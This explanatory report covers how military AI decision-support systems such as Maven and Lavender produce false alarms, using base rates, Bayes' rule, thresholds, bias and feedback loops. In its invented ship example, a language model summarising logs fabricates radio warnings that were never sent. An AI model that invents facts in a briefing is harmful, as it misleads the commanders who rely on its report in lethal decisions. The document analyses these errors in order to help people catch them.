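# False alarms from military decision-support AI: how they arise and how commanders can catch them

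## What decision-support systems do and how a false alarm arises

A military decision-support system is software that analyses information or recommends actions while a human makes the decision. Armed forces use these systems to search satellite images for vehicles, keep a running map of ships and aircraft, rank possible threats, summarise intelligence and propose plans. Sometimes the software marks a harmless object, person or event as a threat. This error, called a false positive or false alarm, may lead someone to fire a weapon.

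Decision-support systems are older than modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a tool that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The formula is fixed, so the same input always gives the same answer and an officer can check it by hand. Newer systems rely on machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from Arthur Holland Michel, explains that such a system identifies a missile by how closely it matches the objects labelled "missile" in its training data. There is no written rule that someone could read to see where it will fail.

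Once a person has activated an autonomous weapon, it selects a target and applies force without further human intervention. With a decision-support system, by contrast, a person decides whether to act on the output. But the ICRC warns that a complex system can merge steps that separate people used to carry out, until the human only approves or rejects a finished plan. Nadibaidze and colleagues are also wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software helps.

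### The kinds of system and who uses them

The best-known American example, Maven Smart System, combines several kinds of decision-support system. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon launched in 2017 to run image classifiers over drone video. An image classifier compares part of a picture with patterns learned from its training images, then attaches a label and a score, such as "tank, 0.85". In Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, the reporter Katrina Manson describes five people who watched drone video all day and still missed a lot.

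Maven then became a digital map that draws on about 179 data feeds, according to the latest public figure Manson knew of. Combining reports from several sensors or sources into one picture is called data fusion. The basic unit of data fusion is the track, a running record of one moving object's position and assumed identity.

Other tools score objects, people or behaviour by how closely they resemble known threats. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes software that shows an air defender which airborne objects might be dangerous, or shows a senior commander unusual patterns in an adversary's behaviour. Israel's Lavender, as journalists have described it, scores people.

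Language models, the technology behind chatbots, came later and can read and write text. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* reports an official's account of a tool inside Maven that summarises the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, which used to take staff hours. Nobody has independently verified the time saving. According to Manson, language models in the Iran campaign sped up the process around targeting but did not find the targets.

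The last kind generates courses of action, which are proposed military plans. DefenseScoop (2026) quotes Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, as saying that Maven users now identify a target, develop a course of action and act on it "all from one system". In an example from the ICRC, a descriptive output classifies a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle, while a prescriptive output gives 85% confidence that it is an enemy tank which poses a threat, and adds that long-range artillery is the best response. The prescriptive output contains claims about type, allegiance, danger and tactics, but gives only one percentage.

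Maven has spread quickly. Every combatant command, a headquarters that directs American forces by region or function, uses it (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). An official count in 2025 found 20,000 active users, and in September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of users above 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The following month, the Marine Corps announced access for all its commands, including the reserves (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026).

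Ukraine's armed forces use Delta, a shared digital map of the battlefield. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group it with Maven among systems that gather and sort intelligence from many sources, usually to support targeting. They add that the national systems differ substantially, so a fault in one is not evidence of the same fault in another.

### Why armed forces want these systems

Commanders use decision-support systems to handle large volumes of information and to work faster. Terrill reports that, according to officials, Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day, more than any staff could read. Some estimates in the ICRC report suggest that a search for targets that once took hours could take minutes. American officials say they used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in the first 96 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign, an average of about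 21 an hour.

Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell with roughly 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise; the brief does not attribute quotations from the interviews. The passage containing the staffing claim has no footnote and gives no measure of the "performance" that the corps matched. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco repeat the claim two years later as "20 do the work of 2,000", but they cite the 2024 brief and add no new evidence. A large saving in labour is plausible, but a hundredfold saving has much less support, and neither version of the claim includes a false-alarm rate.

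Army leaders hope to go further and make a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people split that work evenly, with one person per decision, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The ICRC points out that armies have recognised the opposite practice, "tactical patience", as a way to reduce civilian casualties.

Supporters also reasonably expect fewer mistakes. As Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note, NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. Air planners have long kept target lists in separate spreadsheets. If one officer moves a building to the no-strike list, a colleague with an older copy may still plan to hit it. A single shared database would prevent that error, but any wrong entry in it would reach everyone at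 once.

### One ship, from sensor to decision

In an invented example, a grain carrier called the *Marta* is heading for a commercial port beside a naval base in a week when the navy expects an attack from the sea.

The false alarm begins with data collection. The *Marta* broadcasts its name and position by transponder, but jamming in the area blocks the signal for forty minutes. The database stores the gap as "transponder off", which wrongly records missing data as something the crew did. A crew with something to hide might switch its transponder off.

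Next, detection software searches a satellite radar image for bright returns against dark water. It splits the reflection from the *Marta*'s long hull in two and reports a large vessel with a small boat alongside, although no small boat is there.

At the classification step, the image classifier returns "naval supply ship, 0.85". Its training images included many naval vessels, few grain carriers and hardly any pictures as blurred as this one. The problem is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Manson recounts that Maven had this problem in early 2022, when its algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks, and engineers had to retrain them overnight. The score of 0.85 offers little protection because, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn, classifiers can return wrong labels with high confidence.

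A patrol aircraft picks up a military radar signal from a frigate some miles beyond the *Marta*. During fusion, the software attaches the signal to the *Marta*'s track by mistake. Two sensors now appear to identify the *Marta* as a naval ship, although one of them was observing the frigate.

The threat-scoring tool adds points for the naval label, the radar signal, the silent transponder and the course towards the base. The total passes the threshold above which the system raises an alarm. The tool has treated an innocent course as hostile because the grain terminal lies in the same direction as the base.

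Within seconds, the system recommends a list of aircraft and missiles in range. Every option is based on the assumption that the target is hostile, and none is to wait for another satellite pass.

A language model condenses the logs into one page for the briefing. It adds a claim that the vessel ignored two radio warnings, although nobody sent any. This is a hallucination, a false statement that a language model presents as fact.

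The commander makes the decision. The page shows 85%, which is the classifier's score for a type of ship, but the commander reads it as the chance that the ship is about to attack.

One of these errors alone might do no damage, because a person at the next step could catch it. An analyst with the raw image would see one hull, and a radio operator could call the ship. But the ICRC report describes "cascading errors" that pass through every later function, and a commander who receives only the final page cannot see where they began.

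Some planners would accept the risk at sea. Manson heard the argument that commercial ships will have had time to leave a declared war zone, so an algorithm that detects a vessel without identifying it may be good enough. This is more plausible for open ocean than for a city, but it assumes that every harmless ship received the warning and could act on it, and the *Marta*, for example, did not leave.

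### Four causes that people confuse

People who said "the AI got it wrong" after an attack on the *Marta* could be describing any of four faults, and fixing one would not fix the others.

The classifier made its mistake because its model was biased. The software ran as its engineers built it, but the training images were unbalanced, so it will also mislabel the next blurred grain carrier, however good the incoming feed is. Testers can expose the fault by running a large batch of harmless ships through the classifier. The fix is better training data or a rule against using the model in those conditions. According to Probasco, soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps switched off an algorithm when they noticed that its accuracy had dropped.

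The transponder entry and the misplaced radar signal are software or data faults, and the model itself may be sound. If an engineer corrects the input and runs the system again, the points these faults added drop out of the threat score. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco group unrepresentative training data and poor sensor data together as "data failures". That is reasonable in a list of risks, but an investigator has to separate them because retraining a model will not fix a faulty data feed.

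The language model invented the radio warnings, with no faulty sensor or outdated record to account for them. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the two Maven briefs, cautions that language models can present incorrect information confidently and fabricate justifications. An officer can find such a claim by asking for the log entry. When a summary repeats the false "transponder off" record, however, the error is in the database and the language model has copied it correctly.

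The classifier produced a score of 85% and the page reported it accurately, but the commander misread it. Clearer wording on the page and better training for the commander might reduce the confusion, but a more accurate classifier would not. Misreading a score differs from automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it to be wrong. A commander with automation bias could understand the score perfectly and still approve the strike despite a contrary radio report.

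### Counting the errors

To know how often to expect false alarms, a commander needs someone to compare the system's alarms with what the objects turned out to be, because finding the cause of one false alarm does not show how common they are. In a hypothetical example, a system examines 200 vessels, 20 of which are real threats.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threat | 18 detected | 2 misses | 20 |
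| Harmless vessel | 9 false positives | 171 correctly left alone | 180 |

A miss is a real threat that the system does not mark. The detection rate is the share of real threats that it marks, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it marks as threats, here 9 out of 180, or 5%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real threats, here 18 out of 27, or 67%.

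People often confuse the last two figures. The false-alarm rate of 5% is the share of harmless ships that trigger an alarm, not the share of alarms that are wrong, which in this example is one in three. An officer looking at an alarm needs the precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct.

"Accuracy", the share of all cases that the system labels correctly, is even less informative. It is 94.5% here, but a system that never raised an alarm would score 90% and miss every attacker. An engineer cannot remove both kinds of error by moving the threshold. A lower threshold may catch the two boats that the system missed, but with more alarms about ships like the *Marta*.

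## Estimating how many alarms will be false

In the count of 200 vessels above, one ship in ten was a real threat and two alarms in three were correct. Hostile ships are much rarer in most waters. Suppose a system examines 10,000 ships, of which 10 are hostile, with a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, both better than in the earlier example. On average, it marks 9.5 of the hostile ships and about 200 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The officer on watch therefore gets about 209 alarms, and only 4.5% of them are real.

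Even people who work with such figures get this wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it, but doctors often give the 80% detection rate as the answer. An officer who made the same mistake would believe that the ship alarm had a 95% chance of being right.

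### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the general form of this calculation. In words, the probability that an alarm is real equals the number of true alarms divided by the number of all alarms. The odds form is easier to use at a desk:

odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 95 ÷ 2, or 47.5. Before the alarm, the odds that a ship is hostile are 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. After it, they are 47.5 to 999, or about 1 to 21, which is again a probability of 4.5%. The alarm has raised the odds nearly fifty-fold, but the ship is still probably harmless.

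The same formula shows what likelihood ratio a system needs for half its flags to be right. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies it to American tools that predict which defendants will commit violent crimes while awaiting trial. The required ratio is 9 if 10% of cases are real and 99 if 1% are. For 10 hostile ships in 10,000, it is 999, so a system that detects 95% of attackers could raise false alarms on no more than about one in 1,050 harmless ships. The same requirement applies to any method of sorting cases, including human judgement, so a navy would still face it if it replaced the software with a careful officer.

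The 2003 Iraq war provides a real base rate. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot air-defence system and counted nine threatening enemy missiles and some 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. With about 60 Patriot units in operation, there were millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere. Patriot crews engaged all nine missiles, but they also fired at coalition aircraft in two incidents, killing three aircrew. Those two errors amount to about 0.005% of flights but 18% of the eleven engagements. The count excludes alarms that crews rejected, so the precision of the alarms may have been lower than the engagements suggest.

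### What another check adds

Each independent check multiplies the odds again. Suppose the alarm came from satellite images, and an analysis of the ship's radio signals, with the same error rates, also marks the ship as hostile. The odds rise to about 2.3 to 1, a probability of 69%. If a patrol aircraft's camera, with the same error rates, also agrees, the odds rise to about 107 to 1, a probability of 99%.

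The radio analysis cuts the 209 alarms to about 9 hostile ships and 4 harmless ones. The camera then leaves 8.6 hostile ships and, on average, 0.08 harmless ones. But a commander who acts only when all three checks agree will miss 1.4 of the 10 attackers, compared with 0.5 for the satellite images alone.

The multiplication is valid only if the checks' errors are independent. A harmless ship that the satellite classifier wrongly flags must be no more likely than any other harmless ship to be wrongly flagged by the radio analysis. If a second image classifier trained on the same pictures replaced the radio analysis, it might repeat 90% of the first classifier's false alarms and 99% of its correct ones. The alarms would then fall from 209 to about 189, and precision would rise from 4.5% to 5.0%. Testers who measured each classifier separately could still report 95% detection and 2% false alarms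 for both. They would find the problem only by comparing the errors ship by ship.

Language models that look like separate products can make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them, so buying more accurate models may not make their errors independent.

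Taking a majority vote among models does not fix the method either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the exam questions at least one model had the right answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Exam answers and forecasts differ greatly from ship images, so these figures will not carry over. But the results are good reason to reject the assumption that a model from a different supplier provides an independent check.

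The ICRC recommends that users be able to compare an output with another source of information. The comparison provides independent confirmation only if the two sources don't share data, a model or likely errors. Two agencies that rely on the same language model may fail this test, as may two reports based on the same busy sensor. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that a single sensor can flood the data stream until people and computers give it too much weight.

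### Choosing where the alarm sounds

Someone also has to choose the threshold. In older software it may be a written rule. Just Security gives the example of a system that treats any object moving towards the user at more than 300 knots as a potential threat. In a machine-learning system the threshold is usually a score. The table shows misses and false alarms at three thresholds for the same 10,000 ships, assuming that the scores of hostile and harmless ships form two bell curves of equal width.

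| Threshold | Hostile ships detected | Hostile ships missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7.3 | 2.7 | 10 | 42% |
| Middle | 9.5 | 0.5 | 200 | 4.5% |
| Low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 1% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. It comes from signal detection theory, the study of how people and instruments distinguish signals from noise. Changing the threshold selects another point on the curve, while a better sensor or model can move the whole curve. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) shows that in mass surveillance, false flags fall very quickly as the threshold rises, but beyond a certain point true detections also collapse. Precision can then approach 100% only because the system hardly ever raises an alarm.

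### When an alarm justifies action

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability that a ship is hostile. C_false is the extra harm from acting against a harmless ship instead of leaving it alone, and C_miss is the extra harm from leaving a hostile ship alone instead of acting. If the commander acts, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If the commander holds back, it is p × C_miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when

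p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

This rule is based on the principle of choosing the option with the lowest expected cost, as stated in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001).

If the proposed action is to send a patrol aircraft, and missing an attacker is 99 times as bad as wasting a flight, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. A single alarm is enough, because it raises the probability that the ship is an attacker to 4.5%. If the action is instead to sink the ship, and sinking a harmless ship is nine times as bad as missing an attacker, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. Two independent alarms raise the probability only to 69%, so three are needed.

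Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* makes the same point with fire alarms. Most are false, but leaving a building is a minor inconvenience, so a low threshold is sensible.

The rule can also be used in reverse, to work out from someone's threshold how they weigh the two kinds of error. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy. A commander who would fire once the chance of an attack reached 20% is likewise treating a missed attacker as four times as bad as the destruction of a harmless ship. Stating the judgement in these terms lets other people challenge it.

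Commanders can often check before they choose between firing and doing nothing. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) analyzes the case where a human review carries a fixed loss and always gives the right answer. Review is then the best choice whenever the probability that the alarm is real falls between two thresholds. If a patrol flight counts as a loss of 1, a miss as 99 and a wrongful sinking as 891, the flight has the lowest expected loss at every probability from about 1% to 99.9%. Even the ship with three alarms would get a closer look before anyone fired. In practice, reviewers make mistakes and an attacker may strike during the wait, so the range where review is best is narrower.

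All of this requires calibrated probabilities, which many systems do not supply. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested the rule on uncalibrated scores, counting a wrong automatic action as equal to ten human reviews. The average loss per item was equivalent to 0.248 reviews with a well-calibrated model and 0.99 with a badly calibrated one, which is about the same as sending every item to a person. A standard correction reduced the badly calibrated model's loss only to 0.79. The problem can be worse in military systems. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports in its headline that the real figure "was more like 25%". A commander with a 90% threshold would have acted on that model's output and been wrong about three times in four.

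Calibration makes scores match how often ships are actually hostile, but it doesn't make the system better at telling hostile ships from harmless ones. Pollanen proves that rescaling scores while keeping their order leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged at the corresponding thresholds. In the extreme case, a system that gave each of the 10,000 ships a 0.1% chance of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated but useless for picking out the hostile ones.

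### Lowering the threshold in wartime

Commanders have two good reasons to lower the alarm threshold in a war. More of the ships may be hostile, so a weaker score is enough to reach the same probability of hostility. A miss may also do more harm, for example when a troopship is in the harbour, so a lower probability is enough to justify acting.

Suppose that war raises the number of hostile ships from 10 to 100. At the middle threshold, precision rises from 4.5% to 32% with no change to the software. If the navy then moves to the low threshold, it catches about four more attackers and gets about 790 more false alarms, or about 190 for each extra attacker. That is a tenth of the peacetime figure of about 1,900, but moving all the way to the low threshold is still a mistake if a miss is only 99 times as bad as a wasted flight. The move would become reasonable if the navy judged a miss to be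 about twice as bad as that.

Fear can also rise without any increase in the number of attackers. If there are still only 10 hostile ships, the watch will get about 1,000 alarms at the low threshold instead of 209, and 99% of those 1,000 will be false.

According to the Defense Science Board, the Patriot system in Iraq ran largely automatically and crews had learned to trust its software. This would have suited heavy missile attacks, but those did not come, and most of what the crews saw was friendly aircraft. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the US Army later allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, while engagements of ballistic missiles usually stayed automatic. This division is sensible because crews are much more likely to encounter friendly aircraft than friendly ballistic missiles.

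Probasco and colleagues recommend that commanders adjust the use of decision-support systems as they adjust rules of engagement, and keep every deployment reversible. A wartime setting could become permanent, or human checks could weaken just as the alarms multiply. Probasco and colleagues cite reports that Israel used its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems with extensive oversight before October 2023 and with much less afterwards.

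### What frequent false alarms do to users

People who have answered many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to the next one or ignore it, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Signal-detection research distinguishes compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (relaxing while it is silent). Frequent false alarms mainly reduce compliance and frequent misses mainly reduce reliance, although each can affect both. The size of the effect varies with the task, and the evidence for military crews is weaker. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) asserts that operators in 2003 learned to distrust confident classifications that had proved wrong, but gives no measurement of how their behaviour changed.

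The ship example shows how such distrust could develop. At the middle threshold, there is about a 40% chance that an officer's first 20 alarms will all be false. A new officer who confuses precision with the detection rate will trust the alarms too much at first, and may stop believing them altogether after a month on watch.

If the watch ignores an alarm triggered by a hostile ship, it misses that ship. Suppose that 1,000 alarms overwhelm the watch, which checks only half of them, chosen at random. With the low threshold, it would then find about 5 of the 10 hostile ships. With the high threshold, it would have found 7.3 and had only 17 alarms to check. Testers who measure the software without its users would wrongly rank the low threshold above the high one.

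Telling operators to concentrate harder is unlikely to solve this. Brookings quotes John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study the Patriot shootdowns, as saying that humans are very poor at monitoring an automated system and stepping in when it fails. Fewer alarms would help, as would separate alarm levels, with the most urgent reserved for ships that independent sources have marked. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes a version of this for computer-security teams, in which the cost rule sets the threshold but an analyst still receives highly uncertain alerts that fall slightly below it.

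Probasco and colleagues prefer to state how often an outcome followed the same indicators in the past, rather than give only a "90% chance". For the ships, the alert could read "about 1 in 20 past alarms like this one was a hostile ship". That would give an officer reason to hold fire and check the ship.

### Where the numbers are weakest

The base rate is usually the least certain figure, because nobody knows how many hostile ships are at sea. The precision of a single alarm is 0.5% if 1 ship in 10,000 is hostile and 32% if 100 are. Over the same range, the precision of two independent alarms runs from 18% to 96%. An analyst who reports only the middle value, 69%, hides most of the uncertainty. It is better to show the whole range and check whether the decision changes within it. In this example, a decision to fire only if precision reaches 90% would depend almost entirely on a guess about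 the base rate, while sending an aircraft would be right across the whole range.

A model can pick up a false base rate from its training data without anyone noticing. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, note that developers often train medical models on groups with a more even mix of patients with and without a condition than doctors will see, and they give a correction based on Bayes' rule. If half the ships in a training set were hostile, a calibrated score of 85% means odds of 5.7 to 1 that a ship is hostile. At sea, where 10 ships in 10,000 are hostile, the same score means a probability of about 0.6%. The correction assumes that each kind of ship, hostile or harmless, looks the same at sea as it did in training.

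An adversary will try to break that assumption. The ICRC warns that deceptive forces can quickly make training data obsolete, and a navy that learns what triggers the alarm will send ships that do not trigger it. If detection falls from 95% to 40% while the false-alarm rate stays at 2%, the probability that two independent alarms are correct falls from 69% to 29%, and the absence of an alarm is much less reassuring. Even the original error rates may be unreliable. *Artificial Intelligence And War* (Kuntz, 2025) found no sign that the Pentagon had department-wide measures of accuracy, although some individual programmes had excellent ones.

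More data will not settle how much weight each kind of error deserves. Pollanen notes that American law has no agreed probability of future crime that justifies holding a defendant before trial, and courts have had far longer to consider that question than armed forces have had with machine-made alarms. Two officers can accept the same 69% and disagree about firing because they value a lost frigate and a grain carrier's crew differently. The rule exposes that disagreement, but it cannot make an attack lawful. The ICRC holds that technical indicators can never replace a human judgement about whether a target is lawful, so a commander whose calculation favours firing must still make that judgement.

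## Checking training data for bias

The error rates in the ship calculations depend heavily on the examples the model was trained on. To build a classifier like the one that mislabelled the *Marta*, engineers collect satellite images and analysts label each one "naval" or "civilian". A training program runs an image through the model, compares the score with the label, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the next score slightly closer to it. After many thousands of adjustments, the model gives high scores to images with the features that the "naval" examples shared and the "civilian" ones lacked. The program cannot check whether the labels are true or whether those features have anything to do with being a warship.

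Researchers use the word "bias" in two senses. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) describes a neutral sense, in which a self-driving car trained in London is biased because it drives better there than elsewhere. In the other sense, bias is unfair treatment of people based on sex, ethnicity, age or similar traits, and Blanchard and Bruun suggest that governments adopt a definition along those lines. Anyone looking for the causes of false alarms needs the neutral sense as well, because wrongly labelling a grain carrier can kill its crew even when the error has nothing to do with such traits.

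### How harmless things come to look threatening

A model trained on 4,000 images of naval vessels and 50 of grain carriers can score well in training while learning almost nothing about grain carriers. The training data may also lack examples of things an army is supposed to protect. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a system for recognising protected buildings whose developers treat Western architecture, such as the typical Western church, as the standard for all civilian buildings. The system could fail to recognise a place of worship in another style.

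Adding data does not always help, because a model can learn a false pattern from accurate records. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, including 100 militants. The army watches the northern district closely and identifies 80 of its militants, but identifies only 20 in the south. All 100 labels are correct, so an auditor who checked them one by one would find no mistake. But a model trained on them learns that northerners are four times as likely as southerners to be militants, so harmless northerners will get more of the false alarms.

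A policy decision can also make labels wrong. Where an armed group runs the government, somebody has to decide whether its police officers, clerks and rescue workers count as members of the group. If analysts label rescue workers as militants, training will associate their pattern of phone calls with militancy, and the model will give higher scores to ambulance drivers and anyone else who makes similar calls.

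No sensor can measure allegiance, so developers use proxies, which are measurable things that stand in for it. Age, sex, location and phone use are tempting proxies for membership of an armed group, but they are dangerous because so many civilians share them. Deleting the sensitive fields may not solve the problem. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a model can reproduce a social bias from patterns in the remaining data that its developers never noticed. For example, a model without a "sex" field may still infer a person's sex from a first name.

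Image classifiers can also learn accidental cues. If most of the warships in the training images are docked at the long piers of naval bases and most of the cargo ships are at sea, the easiest way for the model to separate the two groups is to detect a pier. The *Marta*, approaching a port beside a naval base, would then get a high score because of the piers behind it. Testers can check for this by erasing the ship from the picture and running the classifier again. If the score barely changes, the model was relying on the background.

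The last gap is data on ordinary civilian life, which intelligence agencies have little reason to collect and label. In a late 2024 investigation of Israel's military AI, republished by the New Zealand Herald, the Washington Post reported that Hamas operatives in Gaza often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and that the software could not distinguish calls that used the code from conversations about fruit. Israel also trained an image algorithm to find a type of fabric that militants used to hide digging for buried rockets. To be useful, such an algorithm also needs pictures of the same fabric in ordinary use, such as on farms and building sites.

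### When the training data no longer match the world

Even a well-balanced training set goes out of date when people's behavior changes. This distribution shift can turn a useful clue, such as a change of phone, into a source of false alarms. Suppose that before a war, 5% of civilians and 40% of militants change phones in any three months. By Bayes' rule, a change of phone multiplies the odds that someone is a militant by 8. Once bombing starts, people lose their phones, borrow others or buy new ones, and the shares rise to 50% of civilians and 60% of militants. A change of phone should now multiply the odds by only 1.2. A model that still uses 8 overstates the odds nearly sevenfold for the half of civilians who changed phones.

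The US Air Force encountered distribution shift when it tested the experimental program mentioned earlier, which was about 25% accurate at a stated confidence of 90%. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports an explanation from Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence official. He said that engineers first gave the program data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson blamed the training data for the poor result and said the Air Force should continue to pursue AI for detecting targets.

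The test is good evidence that a classifier can fail badly without its confidence falling, but it is much weaker as a measurement. Simpson's figure of "maybe about 25 percent" was a spoken estimate, and he did not separate misses from false alarms. The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so his account does not show which change caused the errors. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions", which makes an experimental test sound like combat. The figure describes one experimental program in 2021 and is not a sound estimate of the error rate of the systems that armed forces have in 2026.

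A more lasting cause of the shortage of suitable training data is that militaries have limited access to their opponents' equipment. A self-driving car company can send out more cars to photograph pedestrians in the rain, but an air force cannot photograph Chinese or Russian missiles whenever it likes. Its archive may contain plenty of overhead images but few from any other angle. An opponent can also hide equipment until a war begins, then repaint it or move it into surroundings that appear in no training image. Once fighting starts, images arrive quickly, but labeling them reliably takes longer because someone has to establish what each object was. The model is therefore likely to be least accurate in the opening weeks, when commanders may want it most.

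### When past strikes become training labels

An army short of labelled training data may be tempted to use records of its own strikes. In a hypothetical example, engineers train a model on 1,000 people whom investigators have shown to be militants. Each month the model flags another 1,000 people, the army strikes all of them, and a clerk records every one as a "confirmed militant". The engineers add these records to the training data and retrain the model.

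Even with perfect labels, 10% of the flags would be wrong. Wrong labels make this worse because the model also learns to flag people who resemble the civilians on the list. We assume that each percentage point of wrong names on the list adds one percentage point of wrong flags.

| Month | Names on the training list | Wrong names on the list | Wrong flags among the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
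| 2 | 2,000 | 100 (5.0%) | 150 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 250 (8.3%) | 183 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 433 (10.8%) | 208 |

By the fourth month, the share of wrong flags has doubled, and the army has struck about 640 civilians. The army's records show no errors because they list everyone it struck as a militant. A tester who checked the system against those records would conclude that the system had been right every time.

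How fast the error grows depends on the assumptions. If each wrong label had half as much influence, there would be about 145 wrong flags in the fourth month, and the number would eventually level off at 200. If the engineers instead discarded the old names each month and trained only on the latest strikes, wrong flags would rise from 100 to 200, 300 and then 400, because the discarded names were the only ones that anyone had properly checked. Training only on the latest strikes would be a sensible way to keep up with a changing enemy if the new labels were sound.

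The army can weaken the loop by recording "struck" and "confirmed" separately, and by training the model only on people whose status an investigator has established from evidence that did not come from the model. Investigators would be correcting the records of people who were already dead, but if they found and removed 80% of the wrong names each month, the fourth month would have about 117 wrong flags instead of 208.

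Developers can keep machine-made findings out of the training data only if they know which ones they are. According to The New Zealand Herald, reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. One former senior official doubted that even the person who prepared the report knew. This makes a feedback loop possible, but it does not show that one occurred.

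### Lavender

Most of the public account of Lavender, Israel's system for scoring people as suspected militants, comes from +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024). The article relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who said they had first-hand involvement with AI-generated targets during the war in Gaza.

According to these officers, the software processes surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group, and looks for them in everyone else. Almost every resident gets a score from 1 to 100, and a high enough score makes a person a potential target. The New Zealand Herald's sources also describe a score for the likelihood of membership. They say that being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant could raise it, as could frequent changes of address and phone number,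 which war forces on many civilians.

The officers' account of the training data includes several of the faults described above. One source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers. He objected that this made the system more likely to select civilians. Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology* states more generally that overly broad categories in training data produce systematically flawed outputs. The system may also have faced a distribution shift from the start. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If the known members in the training data were mostly more senior, the model learned the habits of senior operatives and was then used to search for junior ones.

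The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. They found that it had correctly identified an affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved general use of Lavender's lists, which had previously been only an auxiliary tool. B. said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

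This is the source of the widely quoted 10% error rate, which is the share of selected people who were wrongly selected. In the terms used here, it implies a precision of 90%. The false-alarm rate would be far lower. If the 10% applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 were wrongly marked, which is roughly 0.16% of Gaza's other residents. A developer could therefore truthfully advertise a false-alarm rate below one in 500 even if the system had wrongly listed 3,700 people as targets.

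There are good reasons to doubt that the 10% applied to all 37,000. A random sample of several hundred estimates the error rate to within a few percentage points, but only for the threshold in force when the staff drew the sample. B. said that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets, and that a broader definition of an operative brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Suppose the list had 20,000 names when the staff checked it and later grew to 37,000. If half of the added names were wrong, the overall error rate would be 28%.

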